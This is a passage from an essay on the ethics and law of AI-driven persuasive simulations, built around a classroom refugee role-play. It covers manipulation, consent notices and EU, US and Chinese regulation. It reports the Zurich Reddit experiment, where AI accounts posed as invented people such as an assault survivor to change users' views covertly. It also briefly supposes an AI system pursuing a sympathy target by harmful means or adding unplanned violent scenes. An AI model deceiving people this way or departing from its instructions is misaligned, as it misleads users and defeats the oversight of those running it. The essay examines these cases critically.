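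A student is in tears during a simulation, but she has no way to stop it and her teacher tells her to finish. Nothing is false or hidden, so most of the accounts don't count this as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues deliberately left physical coercion out of theirs. Some philosophers, however, count pressure as manipulation. In a standard example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the peace. A student may say what her teacher wants to hear for the same reason, especially if the teacher marks her work.

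Sophie Gibert, another philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Her view is doubtful as a general theory, but it fits this case, because a distressed student should be able to leave the simulation whether or not keeping her there counts as manipulation.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the teacher uses the invented massacre to teach something true, that civilians in the region are in great danger. Most philosophers think that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for instance to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. But a lesson isn't an emergency, and the teacher could find a real attack to describe. Her method may also defeat her purpose, because some students will stop believing in the danger when they discover that the massacre never happened. Until then, their belief is true, but they can't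 defend it because the evidence they were given is invented.

A slanted simulation is harder to judge when it corrects an existing slant. Suppose the students have spent years watching videos that show refugees only as criminals. On Noggle's account, whether the simulation is manipulative depends on which way the teacher is trying to move them. If they pay too little attention to refugees' suffering, a very one-sided story might bring them closer to a fair view, and it wouldn't be manipulative.

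That may be right in principle, but the teacher doesn't know enough to apply it. Her students haven't all watched the same videos, so a story that corrects one student's view may push another's too far. The anti-immigration group can also use the argument if it thinks schools are already too sympathetic. It is safer to be open about the correction, for example by telling the class that they will see a side the videos leave out. The lesson is then openly one-sided, like a speech in a debate.

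Finally, consider the man who suspects that he is unfair to refugees and orders the simulation for himself. His request could mean at least three things:

- He already thinks refugees deserve sympathy and wants to feel it. Noggle regards it as therapy, not manipulation, when a psychologist conditions a patient to want what the patient already sees reason to want. A simulation could do something similar for the man's feelings.
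- He wants to hear the best case for the other side. This is ordinary persuasion, and he knows it is coming.
- He wants to believe that all refugees are honest, whether or not they are. His request doesn't make the belief true or give him any evidence for it. An AI system that invented evidence would be helping him deceive himself.

Even with the first request, the man's agreement at the start can't settle everything. Paul argues that people can't fully know before a transformative experience what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. The man may agree to a change he would have refused if he had understood it, or come to value a change he would once have dreaded. He needs to be able to pause, and to look back a week later and ask whether he has good reasons for his new view.

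### What to check in a design

One can examine a lesson without first settling the definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of manipulation's typical features it has and how strongly it has them. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem.

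The features in this table come from the accounts and cases above.

| Feature | How to check it | Yes or no, or a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the real world | List every factual claim in captions and dialogue, and look each one up | Yes or no for each claim |
| Hidden aim or sponsor | Ask whether students know what the requester hopes for, who paid and who chose the scenes | Mostly yes or no |
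| Private information | See what the software knows about each student and whether she offered it for this purpose | Yes or no |
| A way out | Try to stop halfway, and find out what it costs | Yes or no, though the cost can vary |
| Typical people and events | Compare the cast and plot with surveys and with several real accounts | Degree |
| Realistic odds | Play each route many times and compare the results with official figures | Degree |
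| Feelings that fit the subject | Ask whether the scene would move students for reasons unrelated to refugees | Degree |
| Room to disagree | Count the characters, choices and pauses that let a student object | Degree |
| Reasons for including each scene | Ask whether the requester would keep the scene if it were less informative but just as moving | Degree |
| Openness to evidence afterwards | Give students contrary evidence a week later and see whether they consider it | Degree |

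The reasons for including a scene used to be the hardest item to check. Noggle thought that outsiders could seldom tell whether someone was acting manipulatively, because they would have to know that person's beliefs and intentions. Someone requesting a simulation from an AI system often writes these down in the prompt. "Show the choices a family faces when the visa office closes" is a different request from "make them cry and blame the government". People can disguise their aims in a prompt too, but a school could at least ask to see it.

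Any of the yes-or-no faults is usually enough reason to change the design, and most are easy to fix. Matters of degree call for judgement, because no simulated family is perfectly typical and a story in which every character gave both sides would be unbearable. A moderate slant matters less if students can leave, know the aim and will hear from people in the border town next week, and more if the simulation is all they will ever learn about refugees.

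## What should participants be told, and what must they agree to?

Even if the refugee lesson passes every check on its design, the students should have some say in whether they take part. Their agreement means little unless they know what they are agreeing to, but the teacher can't tell them everything. If they know that the driver will take the family's money and never come back, they won't trust him, and they will learn little from the scene. The best compromise is probably to tell them the aim, the kind of distress to expect and how to leave, but to keep the plot secret and correct any false impressions before they go home.

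### What researchers owe their participants

Psychologists know this problem well, because many of their experiments work only if participants don't know the real research question. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) is a draft revision of the profession's US rules. A task force was due to discuss the current draft at the association's August 2026 convention, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

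Under the draft, psychologists may deceive participants only if they can't get the value of the research any other way, and never if they can foresee severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception no later than right after collecting the data, and let participants withdraw their data. The existing rules are much the same on these points.

By this standard, the teacher may keep quiet about the driver. That would hardly deceive students, who expect a story to hold back some of its plot, as readers of a thriller do. She must not hide her aim or use the invented massacre, because she can teach students how families travel without doing either.

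The rules don't bind schoolteachers and were never meant for ordinary lessons. The draft lets psychologists study normal educational practices without asking for consent if nobody would reasonably expect distress or harm. A scene in which a student's little brother may die would be hard to fit under that exemption, even if a teacher argued that simulations are now a normal practice.

The draft's rule on debriefing is also too weak for this purpose, because it requires psychologists to correct only the misconceptions that participants express about the research. A student could understand how the lesson worked and still go home believing that visa applications always fail.

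### A code for virtual reality

Madary and Metzinger (2016), in *Real Virtuality*, proposed a code of conduct for virtual reality. They want researchers to tell participants that immersive experiences can have lasting effects on behaviour, and that some of the risks may still be unknown. They argue that respect for a participant's autonomy requires that she at least know, before she puts on the headset, that the experiment might change her behaviour without her noticing. But researchers needn't name the particular effect they are studying, since that could spoil the result.

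This exception makes sense in a laboratory, where the researcher wants to find out whether a headset makes people more generous. It doesn't suit the refugee lesson, because the teacher already knows which effect she wants. If she told her class only that the simulation "may have lasting effects", she would satisfy this part of the code while hiding the effect she wants to produce.

Madary and Metzinger discuss a case closer to hers, in which virtual reality serves as a kind of public service announcement that might get people to save more for retirement or become less prejudiced. They warn that such a programme could violate the autonomy of people who hadn't asked to change, even if its aims were good. They see no problem if violent offenders volunteer for a simulation that makes them feel empathy for their victims. But they foresee governments making such treatment compulsory, and compare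 this to *A Clockwork Orange*. A history lesson is far milder, but there too someone in authority has decided which feelings the participants lack.

Ordinary users should get warnings as well. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *First code of conduct for the use of virtual reality established* lists what Madary and Metzinger want them to know about, including the risk of psychological trauma and the "powerful unconscious influence" of advertising. A school should be careful with wording this strong. Few researchers have checked whether the effects last, so it is more accurate to tell participants, "We don't know how long the effects last."

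Madary and Metzinger also insist that suffering in a virtual environment is real suffering, since people react strongly even when they know their surroundings aren't real. Text alone can cause such suffering. In 1993, a player in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, took control of other players' characters and forced them into sexual acts. At least one of those players reported psychological trauma. A typed role-play about fleeing a war therefore needs a content warning too.

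Consent may not be enough for the most realistic scenes. *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality* (2018) argues that it can be unethical in itself to design experiences that combine "perspectival fidelity" (roughly, how closely the view matches seeing through one's own eyes) with "context realism" (roughly, how possible the situation is in real life). A border search in a headset has a high degree of both. The teacher could reduce them by having the students read that scene instead, and they would probably still learn most of what it teaches.

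### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of AI persuasion without consent happened on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to test whether the replies could change people's minds. The team checked the replies for harmful content before posting them.

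The bots made more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that these identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team found the AI posts three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

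The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators did not know about the experiment while it was running. They told users about it on 26 April 2025. The moderators called it "psychological manipulation", while the researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

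The university at first stood by its approval, though it had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before and that the forum experiment was one of its four studies. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the claim about persuasiveness is hard to check.

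The researchers' one good argument was that people came to this forum to have their views challenged, so in a sense they had already agreed to persuasion. But they had agreed to hear from other people with real opinions and real pasts, not from any persuader using any method. Someone who changes her mind about sexual violence because an AI posing as a survivor disagreed with her has given weight to an experience that nobody had.

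Checking the comments didn't solve this, because a reviewer could remove an insult and still approve a false identity. The moderators also doubted that the secrecy was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI researchers had used data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Old data arguably can't show how people respond to an AI system in a live debate, but that would be a reason to find volunteers and tell them that some of their opponents might be AI systems.

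Covert persuasion may also be less powerful than the Zurich figures suggest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom were assigned a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens an argument.

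Even persuasion this weak requires permission. Reading someone else's diary is wrong even if nothing in it is interesting, and the Reddit users would have had the same complaint if no one had changed their mind. Kalla also argues that experiments overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A school can force students into them, so it has more reason to ask permission.

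### Four ways to keep a surprise

A student who agrees to "an immersive experience about migration" has agreed to very little. She might expect a documentary, and she hasn't agreed to let someone try to change her politics. The teacher could make her agreement more meaningful in four ways.

| Approach | What students know beforehand | What can still surprise them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
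| General consent in advance | Some lessons this year will try to change their views | Which lessons, and how | They may have forgotten by then |
| Purpose without plot | The aim, who chose the scenes, and the kind of content | What happens | The lesson may have less effect |
| Staged consent | The same, plus a warning before each difficult scene | What happens between the warnings | Interruptions break the mood |
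| Debriefing with a right to withdraw | Little or nothing | Everything | It comes after the influence |

General consent works best when people share the purpose and the surprise is short. Staff who agree to unannounced fire drills lose ten minutes and soon learn it was a drill. A student who agreed in September to "some persuasive lessons" is in a worse position in March, because she has to wonder whether each lesson is one of them or stop wondering altogether.

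The teacher can tell students the simulation's purpose without revealing the plot and still keep most of what she needs. They can know that she hopes to make them more sympathetic and still have no idea whether the driver is honest. Experiments on political chatbots suggest that the lesson could change fewer minds if students know its purpose, but she has least right to any part of the effect that depends on their not knowing. Disclosure may also lead some students to distrust the true parts of the simulation, so she should show them the evidence afterwards.

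People often can't tell beforehand how an experience will feel, so agreeing at the start shouldn't count as consent to the whole lesson. With staged consent, the software might pause before a scene at a border, warn that a guard will shout and search the family, and offer a written summary instead. This reduces the tension a little. The AI system must also keep to the plan, because the warning won't prepare participants for a shooting that the model adds on its own.

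Madary and Metzinger warn that someone who consents to recording in one virtual place may forget about it after moving to another, so they suggest keeping a small symbol in view throughout the recording. A similar symbol could remind students that their teacher is changing the scene while they are in it.

Debriefing is necessary but can't replace consent. A participant in an experiment can withdraw her data and have it deleted, but withdrawing after a simulation can't undo a student's hour of fear, or a belief that has already become part of how she thinks about border guards. If she would have refused to take part after learning the truth, she should have had the chance to do so before the simulation began.

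### People who can't easily say no

Students may agree because the teacher marks their work. The American Psychological Association's draft has a rule for psychologists who do research on students they supervise or grade. They have to make sure the students understand several things:

- Taking part isn't compulsory.
- There is a fair alternative.
- Refusing or dropping out won't count against them.
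- They can complain to someone other than the researcher.

The researchers also have to disclose and resolve any conflicts of interest first.

The teacher could easily adopt all of this, but the alternative for students who opt out needs some thought. If one girl goes to the library with a worksheet while everyone else puts on a headset, the class will ask why, and the answer may be that she fled a war herself. It would be better to let students choose privately a few days earlier, and to make the written version good enough that several pick it for ordinary reasons.

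Sixteen-year-olds can understand most of what they need to know, though in research the draft would still require both the student's own agreement, which psychologists call assent, and consent from a parent or guardian. A seven-year-old who says yes to "a game about a journey" hasn't agreed to be led to believe anything. Children that age can come to remember virtual events as real, even if a parent has consented. For them, a teacher should probably use a picture book or puppets instead of the realistic first-person version.

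Employees can have more at stake than a student's mark. An employer may reasonably require a manager to practise responding to a harassment complaint, because that is part of her job. It has much less justification for requiring a simulation designed to change what she thinks about immigration. If the company says the training is about conduct, it should measure conduct. It should also keep recordings of what employees said in the simulation away from their managers. Otherwise employees will give the answers they think are expected, and the company won't learn their actual views.

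People in distress may consent too readily. Suppose a man whose wife died last week asks for a simulation in which she tells him that her death wasn't his fault. He is an adult and the request is his own, but he may feel differently in a month, and he wants most of all to believe what she tells him. A day's delay, a short first session and a friend in the next room would inconvenience him little. Madary and Metzinger recommend that researchers investigate therapeutic uses only with qualified medical staff present, and that they screen participants for conditions that immersion might worsen, such as a persistent feeling that the world or one's own body is unreal.

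A teacher can't screen a class like that, and she shouldn't ask who has lost a relative or lived through a war, because that would force some students to reveal what they want to keep private. She can describe the simulation's contents to everyone and let each student decide whether to take part, without asking for reasons.

### The people in the story

The refugees portrayed in the simulation haven't agreed to it either. Suppose a woman who fled Sudan gave an interview for a charity's written report, and a designer later used it to build a character who answers questions in her voice. She agreed to tell her story once, but not to have a character speak for her to classes of teenagers for years, or to have an AI system make up whatever she left out.

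Under the American Psychological Association's draft, psychologists who use confidential information in teaching have to get written consent or make a reasonable effort to disguise the person. A person is harder to disguise in a simulated character than in a case study. Changing the name does little if the character can still describe details such as a bakery, three brothers and the date of an attack. Combining several people's accounts protects them better, as long as they all know about it and can have their part removed later.

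It is harder to get consent from a group than from an individual. The draft requires psychologists who study a community to seek permission from its leaders too, but refugees have no leader who could speak for all of them. The teacher could at least pay the refugees who check the simulation for accuracy, and let them remove anything false or humiliating. It is less clear that they should be able to remove something true but unflattering, such as a father who fought for one of the armed groups. The same applies to border guards, who also have a reputation to lose but are not usually invited to check.

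Journalists who make immersive news face similar choices and disagree about which alterations are acceptable. A 360-degree camera films everything around it, including its own tripod. Some producers erase the tripod because it distracts the viewer, while others think news footage should show whatever was there. Computer-generated reconstructions raise a larger problem, because someone has to invent every expression and gesture, even when the words come from a recording. In the refugee lesson, erasing a tripod would be harmless, but giving a real guard a sneer that no witness described would be harmful because students will judge him by it.

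### A notice for the refugee class

Madary and Metzinger cite an estimate that an internet user would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy before accepting it. A consent notice should therefore be short enough for people to read. The teacher could give this one to students and parents a week before the lesson, if each line is true.

| Notice | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "On Thursday you can take part in a 40-minute simulation in which you play the eldest child of a family fleeing a war." | Students learn what they will do and for how long. "Can" tells them that they have a choice. |
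| "I hope it will make you more sympathetic to refugees, and I chose the events with that in mind. You are free to disagree." | This is the most important line, because without it they would be agreeing to an experience but not to persuasion. |
| "The school paid for it. No charity or political group chose the scenes." | Students can ask what a sponsor might have left out. If there is a sponsor, its name and aims go here. |
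| "An AI system writes the scenes and plays the characters. The family is invented, but parts of its story come from real people who gave permission." | Students may feel deceived if they find out about the AI later. The second sentence also tells them that nobody took the stories without asking. |
| "Some characters will tell you things that aren't true. We will check the facts together afterwards." | It warns students about the smuggler without giving him away. |
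| "There will be shouting and a search at a border, and someone in the family may die. You will get a warning before the hardest scenes." | Each student can judge whether she wants this, and nobody has to explain why she doesn't. |
| "You can read a written version instead, or switch to it at any point. You don't have to give a reason, and it won't affect your marks." | A choice is worth little if refusing costs something. |
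| "The software doesn't use your school records, and it deletes what you type after a week." | It rules out using a student's private grief, and leaves time to look into complaints. |
| "If you have concerns, talk to me or to the school counsellor, who doesn't mark your work." | Some students won't complain to the person who designed the lesson. |

Students then tick "simulation", "written version" or "I'll decide on the day". The notice doesn't mention the driver or the uncle, so the plot is still a surprise.

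The debriefing needs at least 15 minutes of the same lesson.

| Debriefing | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "The family was invented. These three events happened to real people, and these two did not happen to anyone we know of." | A general reminder that the story is fiction leaves students guessing about which parts are true. |
| "The smuggler said that visa applications always fail. Here are the official figures for families like this one." | It replaces the false claim with a true one, which works better than only withdrawing it. |
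| "The uncle dies in every version. Nothing you chose could have saved him." | Some students may feel guilty about a choice that made no difference. |
| "I left out the people who live in the border town. You will hear from some of them on Monday." | Students can't notice what is missing from a story they have seen only from the inside. |
| "Each of you had a different story. Write down one thing a character told you as a fact, and we will look it up." | The teacher hasn't read thirty AI-written stories, so she needs the students to find the errors. |
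| "You can ask me to delete what you typed today." | This is as close as a lesson can come to withdrawing from an experiment. |
| "If it is still on your mind tonight or next week, here is who you can talk to." | Some reactions come later, when the student is alone. |
| "Next week I will ask what you think and what might change your mind. I won't mark your opinion." | It gives students time to reconsider, and shows the teacher whether they are still open to evidence. |

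A group that wants fewer refugees admitted could use almost the same notice for its simulation of the overwhelmed border town, but it would have to replace "more sympathetic to refugees" with its own aim and name itself as the sponsor. If it would rather not disclose these, parents and teachers have a good reason to turn the simulation down.

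## What does the law require?

A group that hides its name and aims from participants may still be acting legally. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, which mostly require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made images. The EU also bans manipulation by AI, but only where significant harm is likely. Rules against slanted portrayals of the world apply mainly to schools and to companies selling something, and hardly at all to political campaigns.

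### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a few uses of AI outright. One prohibition, in Article 5, concerns manipulation and has applied since February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording. A case must meet all of these conditions:

- An AI system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
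- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to other people.

A companion rule covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It also applies only where significant harm is likely. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

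Suppose the teacher presents the invented massacre as real, and a student then signs a petition she would otherwise have ignored. The technique is deceptive and led to a decision, but signing a petition is hardly a significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply. It would be more likely to apply if a simulated friend talked a lonely widower into giving away his savings. If a student only comes to believe something false and never acts on it, the ban doesn't protect her.

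The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, an AI system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it explains its objectives and how it works. Wiggin adds that it matters whether the system's design undermines people's autonomy. A teacher who tells her class what she hopes the simulation will do is therefore in a much safer position than one who doesn't. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025), so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

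The ban can apply even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, according to both DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. On this point the law is stricter than Noggle's account of manipulation, which doesn't count sincere fanatics as manipulators. If a school told an AI system to raise sympathy scores and the system found a harmful way to do it, the school couldn't defend itself by saying it meant well.

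The Commission also thinks virtual reality increases the risk of sophisticated subliminal manipulation, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). For instance, software could blend a little of the participant's face into a character's. In a 2008 experiment, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues did this with photographs of unfamiliar political candidates, and voters liked those candidates better without noticing why.

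The guidelines treat a visible label on a deep fake as a way to reduce the risk of deception. A label may well stop people from mistaking an invented scene for a recording, but the experiments described earlier suggest that it won't make them harder to persuade.

### Notices, marks and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out what people must be able to find out about AI-made content and characters. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Some duties fall on the provider and others on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. In the refugee lesson, the deployer is the school.

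| Duty | Who has it | What it means for the refugee simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | Students learn at the start that an AI system plays the guard |
| Mark AI-made text, sound, images and video so that software can detect them | Provider | A generated film of the border carries a hidden watermark |
| Tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data | Deployer | None, because such systems are illegal in schools |
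| Label deep fakes | Deployer | The school adds a label that students can see or hear |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking content, a deadline that has now passed. Google released Genie 4 after August, so it would not have qualified for the extra time in the EU. The Omnibus also added bans on sexual deep fakes to Article 5 but did not change the ban on manipulation.

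An AI character must not pass for a person. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one clear notice at the start is usually enough. Reminders are likely to be needed in riskier situations, such as interactions with children and long conversations in immersive settings where people may become distressed. The system must also reveal what it is whenever someone asks. If a student asks Amina whether she is a real refugee, the character can't stay in role and answer yes.

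Providers can skip this notice if the AI is obvious to everyone. The European Commission gives the example of characters in a single-player video game, where clearly no other person could be taking part. Realistic avatars in virtual reality don't qualify, because children and others may be unable to tell them from people.

These rules don't cover everything a participant might want to know. The Commission doesn't count text auto-completion as direct interaction, so the As-If Machine's suggestions may not need a notice. Yet people find it particularly hard to remember later which ideas came from this kind of help. Article 50 also doesn't require a school to tell students that their teacher is changing the scene while they are in it.

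The marking rule treats virtual reality as video. Providers may leave a live scene unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records the scene, and the participants know that it is AI-made. This exemption doesn't apply if the software saves the session for the class to watch again.

### When fiction counts as a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented guard at an invented border crossing can be a deep fake, but a dragon can't. The test is whether the expected audience, including any children in it, could take the content for real, regardless of whether anyone intended to mislead.

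Deployers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose that they contain deep fakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule could cover some simulations, since the Commission mentions virtual reality scenes as a setting where audiences may expect fiction. However, a work that is both creative and informative needs the standard label. The teacher wants her students to learn how such journeys go, so she should assume that her simulation needs that label. The Commission also rules out the lighter treatment for realistic AI-made Holocaust scenes shared on social media.

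A typed role-play can't be a deep fake, because the definition leaves out text. A separate rule requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That rule doesn't cover text that only one class can read, so a text simulation of the same journey, with the same slant, needs no visible label. The provider must still tell students that the characters are AI and, normally, mark the text so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

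The man who orders a simulation for himself has no duties under Article 50, though the provider still does. Researchers who build an AI system solely for a scientific study don't have to disclose it under this article either. The Commission says research ethics still apply, so the exemption wouldn't excuse another experiment like the one on Reddit.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). It covers watermarks and labels, but not the notice that AI characters need. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) shows the icons that the Commission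 has proposed for AI-made content. A student who sees such an icon can learn that the guard was made with AI, but not whether real guards behave that way.

### A school, a campaign and an advertiser

If a school in the EU runs the refugee simulation with voiced characters and generated scenes, the notice and the label have to be easy for sixteen-year-olds to understand. Article 5 also bans schools and employers from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The software therefore isn't allowed to make the guard shout louder because the headset detected fear in a student's eyes. It could still respond to a student who types "I'm scared", since typed words aren't biometric data.

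If the school does all this, it has met the Act's transparency rules, even if every guard in the simulation is brutal and every visa application fails. A charity that paid for the simulation may not have to disclose its role. The European Commission says a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. By the same reasoning, a charity that only provides the money has no duties under Article 50.

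Human rights law addresses the problem more directly. In 1976, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a challenge by Danish parents to compulsory sex education. It held that states must ensure that schools convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and may not aim to indoctrinate children against their parents' convictions. The parents lost because the court found that the Danish lessons met this standard. A parent could use the same principle against a slanted simulation. But one lesson in an otherwise varied curriculum would make a weak case, and the judgment would come years after the class had left school.

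Suppose a campaign group puts its simulation of the overwhelmed border town online a month before a referendum on asylum. The simulation needs the same AI notices as the school's. The group must also follow the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025 and covers messages designed to influence a vote or a law. The simulation must carry a label identifying it as political advertising and naming the sponsor and the referendum. A linked notice must give further details, such as how much the group spent.

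To target people online, the group may use only data that they provided themselves, and only if they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. An intake form like the As-If Machine's could still be legal, since participants fill it in themselves, but the group would have to say what the answers are for.

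From December 2027, the AI Act will also classify AI systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk". Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. None of these rules requires the group to include a calm day at the clinic. Lawmakers chose not to regulate the content of political advertising, because a government that could correct its opponents' stories would be more dangerous than a slanted simulation.

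An advertiser, such as a company that sells burglar alarms, might offer homeowners a simulation in which masked men break into a house like theirs, but run away in the version with an alarm. The company probably can't claim the lighter treatment for fiction, because the simulation's purpose is to sell something. The Commission denies that treatment to AI-made videos in the style of a teleshopping channel.

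Consumer law is much stricter with this company than election law is with the campaign group. Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an advertisement whose facts are all correct can still be misleading through its "overall presentation" if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a buying decision she wouldn't otherwise make. The directive also bans materially inaccurate claims about the danger to a family's security if it doesn't buy the product. A simulation in which every house without an alarm gets burgled might count as one.

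The directive still allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally, so the company could argue that customers recognise the simulation as a thriller. A court would have to decide how many of them did. But it could consider the choice of scenes, which the AI Act's labelling rules don't cover.

The same slanted story could be illegal in an advertisement for alarms but legal in a political campaign, as long as the label is truthful. There are good reasons to treat political speech differently from advertising.

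### The United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but states regulate particular uses. California's 2019 law on bots prohibits hiding that a bot is artificial in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the bot is artificial satisfies this law, even if the bot tells a one-sided story.

Newer laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. California also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game. A simulated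 border guard in a single lesson probably isn't a companion under either law, and a 40-minute lesson would end before the first three-hour reminder.

More than twenty states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Most target realistic fakes of candidates, so they usually wouldn't cover a simulation of an invented family or town. The laws may also conflict with the First Amendment. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content. The judge had earlier objected that the label the law required on parody could fill the whole screen.

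An American alarm company has to obey consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against representations or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. These could include a misleading simulation as well as a false statement. Consumer law wouldn't normally apply to a political group that sells nothing.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) made it hard to regulate persuasive fiction. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors and argued that games were special because players take part in the violence. The court answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been making decisions about the plot since at least 1969. A law restricting immersive stories for being too persuasive would probably fail for similar reasons.

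It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects words that a model generates without a human author. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other courts agree, a teacher or campaigner who writes the scenario and chooses the scenes has a much stronger claim to be speaking through the simulation.

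Public schools have more freedom to choose what they teach, but parents can sometimes withdraw their children from lessons. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with parents who wanted to take their children out of lessons using storybooks that conflicted with their religious beliefs. A parent who thinks the refugee simulation is politically unfair couldn't rely on that decision.

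### China

Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required providers to put a prominent notice on the opening image of an AI-generated virtual scene. Providers may also repeat the notice while the scene continues. These rules are clearer than the European ones, but they too concern only how the scene was made.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have prohibited misleading users or setting "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. That prohibition could cover more manipulative simulations than the European ban does, because it would apply even without significant harm. But the authorities would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and a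 government that censors political speech could use that power against any story it disliked.

### Could the law deal with slant?

The simplest reform would be to require AI characters to disclose whom they work for. Rosenberg's proposal for virtual spokespeople, described earlier, would do this for promotions. The European Commission already expects AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating to disclose on whose behalf they act. If regulators extended this to characters in simulations, the school's charity could no longer stay hidden. A sponsor could still pick a neutral name. An announcement in the middle of a scene would spoil the story, but notices before and after the simulation would mostly avoid that.

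Rosenberg has also argued for banning "control loops", in which an AI system watches how someone reacts and adjusts its persuasion until it works. This ban would target something novels and films can't do. But a good tutor also watches for reactions, and a simulation might use the same signals to notice that a student is distressed and pause. The ban would have to depend on the system's purpose, for example by letting the system adjust the difficulty or intensity of a scene but not the case for a political view.

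A more ambitious reform would require balance, which English law already demands of schools. Under the Education Act 1996, schools must forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching and take reasonable steps to present opposing views to pupils in a balanced way. In 2007, a school governor went to court because the government had sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. The judge identified nine errors but allowed schools to show the film with guidance notes that addressed those errors. A debriefing that corrects a slanted simulation could make it acceptable in the same way.

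Requiring balance from everyone would be much harder. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. Critics said the rule encouraged stations to avoid such issues, and the regulator eventually agreed and dropped it. A similar duty for simulations might lead developers to make fantasies and avoid subjects such as refugees. Someone would also have to decide what counts as balanced, such as how many guards in a story can be brutal, and the government shouldn't make that decision for political stories.

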